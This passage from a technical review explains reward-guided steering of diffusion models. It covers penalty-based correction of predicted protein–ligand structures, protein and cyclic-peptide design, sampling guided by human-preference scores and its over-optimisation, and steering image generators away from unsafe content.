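- **Clashes** need only a lower limit. Unbonded atoms should be no closer than the sum of their van der Waals radii, less a tolerance. For two carbon atoms, with radii of about 1.7 Å, a 15% tolerance gives a limit of 2.89 Å.
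- **Planarity** applies to rings such as benzene. The energy fits a plane through the ring and penalises atoms that lie too far from it.
- **Chirality** is handedness. An atom with four different neighbours has two mirror-image arrangements. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the vectors from the atom to three of its neighbours, the sign of u₁·(u₂ × u₃) distinguishes them.
- **Double bonds** hold the groups at their ends on the same side (called Z) or on opposite sides (E). Viewed along the bond, the angle between the groups should be near 0° for Z and 180° for E.

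The sum of these penalties is zero for every structure within the limits, wherever the ligand sits on the protein, so it is not the molecule's physical energy.

### How Boltz steering uses the penalties

Boltz-2 comes with a steered version, Boltz-2x, that applies seven families of flat-bottom penalties. It combines gradients with resampling:

1. Run the network on the noisy coordinates xₜ to get the clean estimate x̂₀.
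2. Starting from x̂₀, take several gradient steps that lower the penalties. Cai and colleagues used 20.
3. Move the noisy coordinates towards the corrected estimate. Boltz-2 adds noise without shrinking the sample (aₜ = 1), so the basic update is xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ + (1 − σₜ₋ₕ/σₜ)(x̂₀ − xₜ).
4. Every three denoising steps, resample the particles, of which Cai and colleagues used three. The weights favour particles whose penalties have fallen.

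BioEmu2 adapts this scheme, and Gastegger and colleagues specify that step 2 differentiates only the penalties, not the network. This avoids the backward pass that DPS needs but adds a further approximation to exact guidance.

### AtomSteer on StereoBench

AtomSteer uses different moves for different violations. It shifts single atoms to correct bond lengths, rotates whole groups around double bonds when the groups are on the wrong sides, and moves the entire ligand when it overlaps the protein. It rotates whole groups because pushing only the four atoms that define the torsion angle would distort the bonds near them. AtomSteer applies these moves to the clean estimate, limits their size and discards corrections that fail its checks. It uses one particle and no resampling.

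Cai and colleagues tested it on StereoBench, a set of 1,103 protein–ligand complexes with structures known from X-ray crystallography. Every ligand has at least one E or Z double bond. For each complex, the table reports results for the pose with the highest confidence score among five Boltz-2 predictions.

| | Unsteered | Gradients only | Boltz steering | AtomSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes physical checks | 51.0% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
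| All chiral centres correct | 51.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| All double bonds within 10° | 59.6% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 79.1% |
| Ligand within 2 Å of its true position | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| Passes checks and within 2 Å | 35.7% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Meets all these criteria | 25.4% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 45.2% |

Gradients alone account for most of the rise in validity, taking it from 51.0% to 90.7%. Resampling adds only one point, and AtomSteer's special moves bring it to 93.4%. Chirality is equally good with all three kinds of steering, and docking success (the share of ligands within 2 Å) barely changes with any of them.

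AtomSteer's clear advantage is in double-bond geometry. Boltz steering usually puts the groups on the correct sides of the bond but leaves it somewhat twisted. In 92.4% of its ligands, every double bond is within 30° of the crystal structure, about the same as AtomSteer's 93.0%. A flat-bottom penalty would produce this pattern, since it applies no force once the angle is inside the permitted range. AtomSteer steers the angle towards exactly 0° or 180°. Crystallographers commonly restrain double bonds to be nearly flat when they fit a ligand to X-ray data, so the reference angles may favour this approach.

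### Projection in the last 40 steps

Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues use simpler corrections that need no gradients. When two atoms in different chains are closer than a minimum distance, a formula moves them apart by a fixed share of the shortfall. For example, two carbon atoms 2.50 Å apart are 0.39 Å closer than their 2.89 Å limit. With the setting for Boltz-2, one step removes a quarter of this shortfall, so each atom moves about 0.05 Å. Similar formulas adjust the ligand's bonds, angles, rings and chirality.

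The timing of the corrections matters strongly. For roughly the first three-quarters of a run, Boltz-2 adds noise at every step, with a standard deviation of at least 1.5 Å in each coordinate. A clash correction moves an atom by at most 0.45 Å, so the noise erases it. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues compared several correction schedules on 134 targets for which unsteered Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid sample. They counted a target as valid if any of five samples passed.

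| When the corrections apply | Valid targets | Local accuracy (LDDT, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only while the sampler adds noise | 2% | 0.81 |
| Last 40 of 200 steps | 100% | 0.81 |
| Once, after sampling | 22% | 0.81 |
| Repeatedly, after sampling | 90% | 0.79 |

Corrections during sampling work better because the network can adapt to them. In 20 runs on four targets with many clashes, the network's next clean estimate undid about 92% of each correction. The small part that remained still added up over 40 steps, and the overlap in the network's estimates fell by 80%, whereas it rose by 12% without corrections.

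Across five benchmarks with 957 targets, the projection method raised the share of valid targets to 100% for both Boltz-2 and a second model, OpenFold-3. For unsteered Boltz-2, the share ranged from 50% to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed. The typical running time was 1.00 to 1.01 times that of unsteered Boltz-2, compared with roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times for Boltz-2x. Boltz-2x also ran out of memory on nine further targets that the projection method completed.

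Each correction is partial, so Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues do not claim a guarantee. Because the validity score covers only the kinds of error that the method targets, they also ran independent checks on protein geometry and packing. The results were mostly reassuring. Corrected and uncorrected structures reached nearly the same energy after a short relaxation under a standard physical force field, but the largest bond-length error in a typical protein rose from 0.070 to 0.114 Å.

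### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies tested Boltz steering on PoseBusters, a benchmark of about 300 complexes that shares its name with the set of checks used to evaluate AtomSteer. Cai and colleagues found that 99.3% of structures were valid with either Boltz steering or AtomSteer, up from 79.1%. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found that 100% were valid with either Boltz steering or projection.

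Steering also had little effect on docking in both studies. Cai and colleagues reported a docking success rate of 83.7% without Boltz steering and 84.1% with it. In the tests by Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, Boltz steering lowered the rate from 68.7% to 64.9% on the single-protein part of the benchmark and from 62.1% to 60.3% on the rest, but these differences are within the statistical uncertainty. Their rates are lower than those of Cai and colleagues even though they come from the best of five samples rather than a single pose, so the two studies must have scored docking differently and their absolute rates are not comparable.

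The two studies disagree most about chirality in unsteered Boltz-2. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues count no chirality errors on PoseBusters, while Cai and colleagues find that only 73.4% of ligands have every centre correct. Sample selection could explain much of the gap. From five samples per ligand, Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues report a valid one if there is one, and otherwise the one with the fewest errors. If each sample had an independent 26.6% chance of an error, all five would fail for about one ligand in 750. But the same ligand probably tends to fail repeatedly, and the studies test chirality with different software, so the gap remains partly unexplained.

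The single-pose results are the relevant ones for a user who generates one structure. The 100% figure means that at least one of five structures is valid, and the user still has to run the checks to find it.

### Valid structures in the wrong place

A structure can satisfy every physical constraint and still be wrong, as Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues illustrate with two PoseBusters complexes. The table lists each complex by its database code and gives the ligand's distance from its crystal position in the best of five samples.

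| Complex | Unsteered | Projection | Boltz-2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7n7h | 0.31 Å | 0.31 Å | 3.71 Å |
| 7p5t | 1.37 Å | 1.37 Å | 11.16 Å |

The Boltz-2x structures are physically valid, but all five samples cluster tightly around a wrong position. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues attribute the clustering to resampling. The penalties cannot correct the mistake, because a physically valid ligand in the wrong pocket has zero energy. These two cases show that this failure can happen, but not that it is common, since average docking success fell only slightly.

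The StereoBench results show on a larger scale that valid structures can be inaccurate. For the 177 complexes released after Boltz-2's training data ended, 97.7% of the structures AtomSteer produced were valid, but only 37.9% of the ligands were within 2 Å of their true position, compared with 38.4% for unsteered Boltz-2. For older complexes, AtomSteer's docking success was 69.9%.

Steering also makes validity a weaker sign of accuracy. Across StereoBench, the ligand is in the right place in 70% of the unsteered structures that pass the checks (35.7/51.0) and in 56% of those that fail. After AtomSteer, it is in the right place in 65% of those that pass, because steering also makes many structures with misplaced ligands pass the checks.

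In materials design, meeting a constraint can conflict with stability. Cai and colleagues used AtomSteer to make a crystal-generating model place magnetic atoms on a kagome lattice, a pattern of corner-sharing triangles that can produce unusual magnetism. The share of crystals with the pattern rose from 0.1% to 98.8%, but the share that passed a computed stability screen fell from 45.2% to 11.4%. About 11% met both requirements, compared with at most about 0.1% without steering. When the target was a simple triangular lattice, 31% met both.

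### Protein ensembles

Many proteins work by switching between shapes. BioEmu2, which Microsoft researchers introduced in November 2026, generates a range of shapes for a protein or complex, in proportions that should match those at room temperature. It can also predict single structures, as cofolding models do.

Gastegger and colleagues applied penalty gradients during roughly the last 20% of denoising, without resampling. The share of structures with at least one clash or distorted bond fell from 70.0% to 1.4% for DNA and from 61.3% to 4.0% for RNA, and accuracy improved slightly for both. These are computed results. The steered and unsteered runs also differed in software version and numerical settings, so steering may not account for the whole change.

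For an ensemble, the proportions matter as well as the individual shapes, and Gastegger and colleagues caution that better geometry does not guarantee better proportions. They do use steering to study rare shapes, but they correct for it afterwards. If the steered samples follow the tilted distribution for energy E, the average of any quantity A under the original model equals

(average of A exp(λE)) / (average of exp(λE)),

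with both averages taken over the steered samples. Suppose a closed shape makes up 1% of the original ensemble, and steering multiplies its odds by 100. Among 1,000 steered samples, about 500 will be closed instead of 10. Reweighting recovers the 1% share, but with a statistical error of about 6% of its value instead of 32%. The gain is smaller if the samples share ancestors through resampling.

The correction requires samples that follow the tilted distribution, and gradients alone do not guarantee this. To meet this requirement, Gastegger and colleagues used the twisted diffusion sampler, with 14 particles per run, on phosphoglycerate kinase, an enzyme that closes like a hinge. The energy was zero near the closed arrangement and rose with distance and rotation away from it. The combined samples extended further towards the closed arrangement than the same number of unsteered samples, and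 the two sets agreed where both had good coverage.

This estimates how often the model produces the closed shape, which may differ from how often the real enzyme adopts it. In tests against molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move, BioEmu2's free-energy errors averaged about 1 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size changes a state's estimated share by a factor of about five. The enzyme result is computed, although the open and closed reference structures came from experiments.

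Steering can also use laboratory measurements directly. *Minimum-Excess-Work Guidance* (2025), by Kolloff and colleagues, adjusts an ensemble so that its averages match measured ones. It minimises the excess work done by guidance along the denoising path, a quantity borrowed from thermodynamics. The KL penalty has a similar property, in that the tilted distribution is the closest to the original model among all distributions with the same average reward. In the earlier two-mode example, a measured average reward of −0.26 would therefore require λ = 1. Kolloff and colleagues used experimental data in this way to correct the ensembles computed with a simplified protein model. They also steered the model towards rare shapes between the folded and unfolded states.

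### Designing new proteins and peptides

In protein design, the reward has to predict how well a new molecule would work, because there is no correct structure to recover. RFdiffusion generates protein backbones, including those of binders, which are meant to attach to a chosen target. In *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering*, Hartman, Wallin and colleagues (2026) steer RFdiffusion by resampling. To score a partly denoised design, they take the clean estimate, propose an amino-acid sequence for it with the network ProteinMPNN, relax the atoms with physics software and compute the binding energy. They can't use gradient guidance because this chain of programs has no usable gradient.

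Hartman and colleagues tested the method on five targets, all toxins and enzymes from two disease-causing bacteria. Steering improved the computed binding energy for every target. It also raised designability by 89.5%, where designability is the share of designs that have favourable predicted binding and that a separate structure predictor folds to within 5 Å of the intended shape. This check is partly independent of the reward, but both results are computational predictions, not laboratory measurements of binding.

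ProteinMPNN proposes sequences at random, so one backbone can receive different scores. In the tuning experiments, averaging the scores of several sequences raised the final reward without reducing the variety of designs. Starting the steering later also helped, probably because early estimates of the clean structure are too rough to score. As in the image experiments, the max and sum potentials gave high rewards but quickly reduced variety, while the difference potential preserved more of it.

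Gradients are poorly suited to designing cyclic peptides. These short protein chains close into rings, which makes them more stable as drugs, but few examples exist for training. A ring requires certain amino acids at certain positions and certain distances between them. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cyclic Peptide Design via Composable Geometric Constraints*, use trained conditioning instead of an added energy term. They train a model on linear peptides, with individual amino-acid types and distances as optional inputs. To design a ring, they combine these inputs in ways that did not occur in training and strengthen their effect with classifier-free guidance.

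The table compares it with an energy-guided version of an existing peptide model. A target protein counts as a success if at least one of five peptides meets the requirements for the ring. The last column uses guidance weight w = 5, the best setting tried.

| Type of ring | Unguided | Energy guidance | Composed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapled (two side chains joined) | 22.8% | 25.4% | 38.6% |
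| Head-to-tail | 30.2% | 61.6% | 74.4% |
| Disulfide (two cysteines joined) | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Bicycle (three cysteines joined) | 0% | 0% | 84.6% |

Energy guidance works reasonably well for head-to-tail rings, which depend on a single distance. It fails completely for the disulfide and bicycle types, which also need the amino acid cysteine at specific positions. With composed conditions, raising the guidance strength w from 5 to 10 cut success on bicycle peptides from 84.6% to 38.5% and pushed their backbone angles much further from those of real peptides.

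These success rates measure only geometry. To estimate binding, Jiang and colleagues simulated one cyclic peptide for each of two target proteins. Both cyclic peptides moved less than the natural linear peptides for the same targets, and their estimated binding energies were more favourable, at −10.7 against −9.7 kcal/mol for one target and −20.4 against −15.2 kcal/mol for the other. Both comparisons come from molecular dynamics, not laboratory measurements.

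## Human preference scores as the reward

Some physical constraints, such as the permitted length of a carbon–carbon bond, are known, but nobody has a formula for how much people will like a picture. Developers of image models therefore train a network to predict which of two images a person would choose, and use its output as the reward. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are widely used models of this kind.

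### From choices between images to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt, two images made for it, and a record of which image a person chose. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, give the formula behind PickScore. The network assigns scores r(A) and r(B) to images A and B, and the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

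The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scoring network so that these probabilities are high for the choices people made.

The formula also gives the strength λ a concrete meaning. Steering multiplies the odds of getting A rather than B by exp(λ[r(A) − r(B)]), which at λ = 1 equals the odds that a person would choose A. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer photographs to paintings for some prompt. Steering at λ = 1 makes photographs 1.5 times as common relative to paintings. At λ = 10 the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the 40% who prefer paintings hardly ever get one. (Rescaling the score, as ImageReward does, changes the unit of λ.)

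A preference score reflects the tastes of the people whose choices it was trained on. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences from people who use text-to-image models. HPSv2's dataset holds about 790,000 choices over some 430,000 pairs of prompt and image, and some of the images are real photographs. A large dataset isn't necessarily representative, since people who use image generators may have different tastes from people who only see the results.

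A single score also doesn't show why an image was preferred. An image can score well because it matches the prompt, is beautiful or has no obvious defects, and a gain in one can offset a loss in another. The score doesn't measure variety across images, because the network rates one image at a time. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 1 may therefore mean different things for two different prompts.

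### A strength for each prompt

Some prompts need little steering because most of the model's images already match them, while prompts for unusual combinations of objects need more. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) sets a target τ for the average reward and uses the smallest λ that reaches it. This λ is easy to find because the average reward under the tilted distribution never decreases as λ increases. Its derivative with respect to λ is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. Of all the distributions that meet the target, the resulting one is closest to the original model in KL divergence.

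Their method, TrailMix, runs four particles with ImageReward and τ = 1. After 10 of the 100 denoising steps, and again after 80, it generates a preview of each particle in eight coarse steps and scores it. It then finds the smallest λ that raises the weighted average score to τ, and resamples. Suppose the first previews score −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, an average of 0.55. That λ is about 0.8, which gives the particles weights of 9%, 16%, 27% and 48%. The fixed λ of 10 that Singhal and colleagues used would give the highest-scoring particle 99.9%. If the previews already averaged 1 or more, λ would be zero and all four particles would continue. If none scored above 1, no finite λ would reach the target, and the method would use a rough estimate from the mean and variance of the scores.

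The table gives results on GenEval and on the RareBench prompts that combine several unusual objects. An object detector and an image–text network check the GenEval images, and GPT-4o rates the RareBench images, so neither score comes from the reward. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Method | SD v1.4: GenEval | SD v1.4: rare combinations | SDXL: GenEval | SDXL: rare combinations | Network evaluations |
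|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45.3 | 37.0 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 200 |
| Best-of-4 | 53.9 | 46.4 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 800 |
| Best-of-8 | 56.3 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1,600 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 53.0 | 46.2 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 800 |
| TrailMix | 56.3 | 57.6 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 928 |

TrailMix matches best-of-8 on GenEval with 42% fewer network evaluations and clearly beats it on rare combinations. But the tie on GenEval depends on the judge. When Gourabathina and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3, rate the same SD v1.4 images, best-of-8 scored 72.4 and TrailMix 69.9. Feynman-Kac steering did slightly worse than best-of-4 in their tests but slightly better in those by Singhal and colleagues.

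Much of the improvement comes from the previews. With SD v1.4, using an eight-step preview instead of the one-step clean estimate raised the overall RareBench score from 57.0 to 61.4. A fixed λ of 1 did as well as an adaptive λ on RareBench, as did a fixed λ of 20 on GenEval. Adapting λ helped most on T2I-CompBench++, a set of prompts that combine objects and attributes, where it scored 50.7, compared with 47.3 for the best fixed value.

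TrailMix returns the highest-scoring of its four finished images, so its outputs don't follow the tilted distribution that motivates the choice of λ. Using τ = 1 for every prompt also assumes that scores are comparable between prompts, which training on pairs does not ensure.

### Guidance with a shorter backward pass

Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, shorten the backward pass that makes gradient guidance slow. Their method works on attention, the part of a transformer network in which each patch of the image gathers information from other patches and from the words of the prompt. Numbers called attention logits determine how much it takes from each. One step runs as follows:

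1. Run the network to get its prediction v, and store the input to one late block. In the smaller model tested, this is the 22nd of 25 blocks.
2. Score the clean estimate and differentiate the reward with respect to that block's attention logits. The backward pass stops there.
3. Shift the logits against the gradient and rerun only the last four blocks. This gives a second prediction, v⁻, with a lower reward.
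4. Continue sampling with v + w(v − v⁻).

The last line has the form of classifier-free guidance, with a deliberately worsened prediction in place of the unconditional one. Jeon and Kim prove that for small shifts this raises the reward of the clean estimate. The method is in effect plug-in guidance restricted to changes that one block's attention can produce. It has no λ and does not target a tilted distribution.

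One experiment used PickScore as the reward to steer FLUX.2-klein, a model that needs only four denoising steps. The results for the 4-billion-parameter version cover 5,000 captions. NoiseTilt, one of the baselines, applies the reward gradient through the noise added at each step.

| Method | PickScore (optimised) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 22.89 | 1.07 | 0.296 | 0.6 |
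| DPS | 23.03 | 1.09 | 0.297 | 2.8 |
| Soft value-based decoding | 23.39 | 1.14 | 0.302 | 4.9 |
| FreeDoM | 24.21 | 1.11 | 0.309 | – |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 1.16 | 0.316 | 3.3 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 1.20 | 0.321 | 1.9 |

RadAG also reached the highest target reward with the 9-billion-parameter version and with an aesthetic reward, and it took 30% to 65% less time than the other reward-based methods. On SD3 Medium, however, FreeDoM reached a higher PickScore (25.59 against 25.27), though it took more than twice as long. On SDXL, three baselines reached a higher PickScore than RadAG. RadAG was also hardly faster than DPS there, because SDXL's different architecture makes the backward pass long even from its middle block.

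The proof does not explain all of RadAG's success. To first order, moving towards an improved prediction should work just as well as moving away from a worsened one. The two were about equal on FLUX.2-klein, but on SDXL, moving towards the improved prediction gave an ImageReward of −0.05, compared with 0.82 for the standard method.

### Steering compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a reward with a KL penalty ideally produces the same tilted distribution as steering. The two methods differ in when they require extra computation, how easily a user can change the goal and, in practice, how far the images drift.

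Manujith and colleagues needed about 336 GPU-hours to fine-tune SDXL at one strength. The fine-tuned model generates images at the original speed, while TrailMix needs 728 extra network evaluations per image. Singhal and colleagues measured 11.5 seconds for an ordinary SDXL image, so the extra evaluations would take about 42 seconds and add up to 336 GPU-hours after roughly 29,000 images. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the hardware differed. Fine-tuning must be repeated for each new reward or strength, while steering needs only a changed setting.

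Gourabathina and colleagues compared TrailMix with two published fine-tuned models. On GenEval, single images from SDXL averaged 55.6, and those from a version fine-tuned on preference pairs averaged 60.1. Choosing the best of four images from the fine-tuned version gave 66.2, below the 69.4 that TrailMix reached with the original SDXL. The fine-tuned version of SD v1.4 averaged 42.8, compared with 44.0 for the original, but its developers had fine-tuned it on prompts about animals, so GenEval hardly tests what it learned.

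A fairer comparison of steering and fine-tuning uses the same reward for both. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) optimised an aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and used ImageReward only to check the results. Among the methods compared, DDPO and TDPO fine-tune by reinforcement learning, and DRaFT fine-tunes by differentiating the reward through the denoising steps. Their own method, DAV, alternates between searching for high-reward samples and training on them. DAS, a steering method from 2025, combines weighted particles with reward gradients.

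| Method | Aesthetic score (optimised) | Variety | ImageReward (not optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (steering) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAS and DRaFT reached the same aesthetic score, but DAS kept the original variety and raised ImageReward, while DRaFT did worse on both. The ImageReward averages for DDPO, TDPO and DRaFT are uncertain, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.0. However, Lee and colleagues evaluated DDPO and DRaFT at the last checkpoint before over-optimisation, so longer training would presumably have given worse results.

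DAV shows that fine-tuning does not have to drift this far. Lee and colleagues attribute the usual loss of variety partly to the form of the KL penalty, which they say favours a single mode. But the tilted distribution, the ideal result, keeps every mode of the original model, so the collapse must come from imperfect training or from leaving out the penalty.

The two approaches can also be combined. Adding a search at sampling time to the DAV model raised its aesthetic score from 8.04 to 9.18 with no loss of variety, though this brings back the extra computation of steering.

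### Borrowing a reward from a smaller model

Fine-tuning a small model takes less compute than fine-tuning a large one, and *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) uses a fine-tuned small model to steer a large one. Ideal fine-tuning changes the small model's density from p(x) to p(x) exp(λ r(x))/Z, where r(x) is the reward. The log of the ratio of the new density to the old one is then λ r(x) minus a constant, so comparing the two versions of the small model recovers the reward up to scale and an additive constant.

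At each step, their method, AlignGraft, runs the large model and both small ones on the same noisy sample and uses the velocity

v_large + w(v_tuned − v_small).

The sampler never evaluates the reward, so the reward can be slow, private or impossible to differentiate. All three models must use the same compressed image representation, text encoders and noising process.

Xie and colleagues prove that the velocity difference transfers the small pair's density ratio exactly at each noise level, but this does not make the finished samples exact. The correct guidance averages over the images the large model could still produce, whereas the small pair supplies an average over the small model's images. Setting w to a value other than 1 also reintroduces the error of scaled classifier guidance. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both approximations.

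One test paired Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, with a version fine-tuned to satisfy GenEval's checks. Steering with this pair raised the 8-billion-parameter Large model's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the tuned small model's 0.93. The share of images with objects in the right positions rose from 28% to 91%. When the small model was tuned on PickScore instead, the steered large model scored 0.336 on HPSv2.1, above the tuned small model's 0.332. The method also improved a 14-billion-parameter video model, using a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models.

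### Detecting over-optimisation

The optimised score goes up whether or not the model is over-optimising it, so it can't be used to detect over-optimisation. One check is to score the images with other preference models. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TDPO, proposed this as a quantitative test, in which a model is exploiting its reward if that reward keeps rising while the other scores fall. DRaFT is a clear case, with its ImageReward score dropping from 0.90 to 0.19.

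The check works best when the second model has different weaknesses. PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, so they may share weaknesses. ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP, so the rise in ImageReward scores in Jeon and Kim's results is better evidence than the rise in HPSv2 scores.

Measuring variety requires several images for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues compared the images using a neural network's features, as did Singhal and colleagues. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that models fine-tuned on preference scores often produce only a few styles, colours or layouts that receive high rewards.

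The most direct check is to show people a steered and an unsteered image for the same prompt, in random order, and count how often they choose each. If PickScore's formula still held for images optimised against PickScore, RadAG's lead of 2.4 points would mean that people choose its image about 92% of the time. Only human raters can test this prediction. Detecting a small true preference, such as 55%, takes around 800 independent choices, which helps explain why automated judges are appealing. The RadAG and TrailMix evaluations both rely on such judges, and Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that these cannot capture every aspect of image quality.

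### KL penalties and adjusting the strength afterwards

A KL penalty slows over-optimisation but does not remove its cause. Liang and colleagues compared fine-tuning runs with and without the penalty and found that, at equal reward, the images showed similar faults. Theory also suggests this, because the penalty determines how far a model moves towards high rewards but not which images receive them.

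Adding a second reward, HPSv2.1, helped more. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the requested objects but often left out the background. Training on both rewards brought back richer scenes. The shortcuts could still return with long enough training, so the team also recommends stopping early.

Since the right strength is hard to know in advance, Manujith and colleagues adjust it after training. Their method, DeRaDiff, blends the original model p with a version fine-tuned at strength λ. Raising the two densities to the powers 1 − m and m and multiplying them gives

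p(x)^(1−m) [p(x) exp(λ r(x))]^m = p(x) exp(mλ r(x)),

which is the tilted distribution of strength mλ, up to a constant. The sampler applies this blend at each denoising step by averaging the two models' predictions with weights 1 − m and m. As with Jiao and colleagues' two-score method, that is only an approximation for finished samples. Every image also requires running both networks.

To test it, they fine-tuned SDXL at six KL weights (the inverse of λ) from 500 to 10,000 and tried to imitate each model by blending from another. For strengths below the trained one, the average PickScore was off by only 0.15%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the score barely depends on the strength in most of this range. Judging by one anchor model's comparisons, PickScore varies between 0.2308 and 0.2314 for KL weights from 1,000 to 10,000 (on a scale 100 times smaller than Jeon and Kim's).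 The typical error is more than half of that 0.0006 difference.

The example images are more persuasive. The model fine-tuned with a KL weight of 500 was over-optimised, and even its PickScore fell to 0.2273. Blending it with the original model at m = 0.25, to approximate a KL weight of 2,000, recovered much of the lost detail and style. Values of m above 1, which extrapolate beyond the trained strength, were less reliable.

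### A flawed reward or a flawed sampler

Steered images can be bad because the reward gives bad images high scores, in which case even a perfect sampler would produce them, or because the sampler doesn't sample accurately from its target distribution, as when plug-in guidance overshoots and removes details from FLUX.1 images. Best-of-n can help to distinguish these causes because it selects images without altering them. If images selected to the same reward level show the same fault, the reward is the cause, but if only the guided images show it, the sampler is the more likely cause. This test doesn't work when the unsteered model almost never produces images with that reward.

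Jeon and Kim's video experiment illustrates the effect of a flawed reward. To make videos loop, they rewarded matching first and last frames. RadAG cut the mismatch by more than 90%, but the amount of motion fell to about 42% of the original, and a competing guidance method reduced motion by nearly as much. Videos with little motion satisfy this reward easily, so more accurate sampling would not solve the problem. Solving it requires changing the reward, for example by adding a term for motion.

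Xie and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they increased w. Scores rose at first and then fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation. But the falling scores included PickScore and GenEval, each measured with the pair trained on it. If a sampler followed the tilted distribution exactly, increasing w could not lower its average reward, so at least part of the decline must come from the approximation. A smaller w or a more accurate sampler would reduce that part, but a better preference model would not.

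When Gourabathina and colleagues raised TrailMix's target from 1 to 1.5, its score on T2I-CompBench++ fell from 50.7 to 46.1. This may be because ImageReward favours images that match these prompts less well, or because stronger resampling left too few distinct candidates among the four particles. Repeating the comparison with many more particles would help distinguish between these explanations.

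## Steering away from harmful outputs

Steering can also make a diffusion model less likely to generate unwanted content, such as nudity, violence or images of a particular person. A neural network has to supply the energy because no formula defines nudity the way a range of lengths defines a valid chemical bond. The guarantees for constraints with an explicit formula therefore do not apply.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

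Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, took the energy from the image model itself. Their method, SLD, extends classifier-free guidance with a second text u, a list of unwanted content such as hate, violence, nudity and weapons. At each step the network makes three predictions instead of the usual two: one without any text, one for the user's prompt c and one for u. The steered score is

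∇log pₜ(x) + s [∇log pₜ(x | c) − ∇log pₜ(x) − m (∇log pₜ(x | u) − ∇log pₜ(x))],

where s is the ordinary guidance scale. The last difference is ∇log p(u | xₜ), so the energy is the log-probability that u describes the image.

The multiplier m takes a separate value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the sample. It is 0 where the noise prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for u by at least a small threshold, and elsewhere it grows with the gap between them. This is meant to change only the parts of the image where the prompt leads towards unwanted content. In all but the strongest setting, the correction also starts only after 7 to 15 steps, which protects the composition. Since m changes with xₜ, no fixed tilted distribution describes the result.

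To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts written by real users and generated ten images for each. Only 1.5% of the prompts had toxic wording, so a filter for bad words would have caught few of them. Two detectors, Q16 for inappropriate content in general and NudeNet for nudity, flagged 39% of the unsteered images. SLD lowered this to 29% at its weakest setting and 9% at its strongest. The detectors' false-alarm rate is also roughly 9%, so the true rate at the strongest setting could be much lower than this test can measure.

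On harmless captions, FID worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting. But people who compared pairs of images rated the steered one equal or better in quality about 63% of the time.

Later tests use prompts that researchers optimised to get past safeguards, and SLD does much worse on them. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that SLD's strongest setting still produced clearly unsafe images for 31.6% of the prompts in one such set and 46.1% in another. On the first set, the weakest setting produced such images for 73.4% of the prompts, compared with 50.6% without steering.

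### Gradients from a vision-language model

The energy can also come from a separate network that recognises what an image shows. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, use an existing vision-language model and a short list of unwanted concepts, with no further training. One step runs as follows:

1. Run the diffusion network on xₜ with the user's prompt and compute the clean estimate.
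2. Take an ordinary deterministic step to xₜ₋ₕ.
3. Recompute the clean estimate from xₜ₋ₕ, reusing the network's prediction from step 1, and decode it into an image.
4. Have the vision-language model assess the image. Its output ℓ is the log-odds that the image contains the unwanted content, which corresponds to a probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).
5. If P is 0.5 or less, keep xₜ₋ₕ and continue.
6. Otherwise, add fresh noise to xₜ₋ₕ and subtract λP∇ℓ, with λ = 10.

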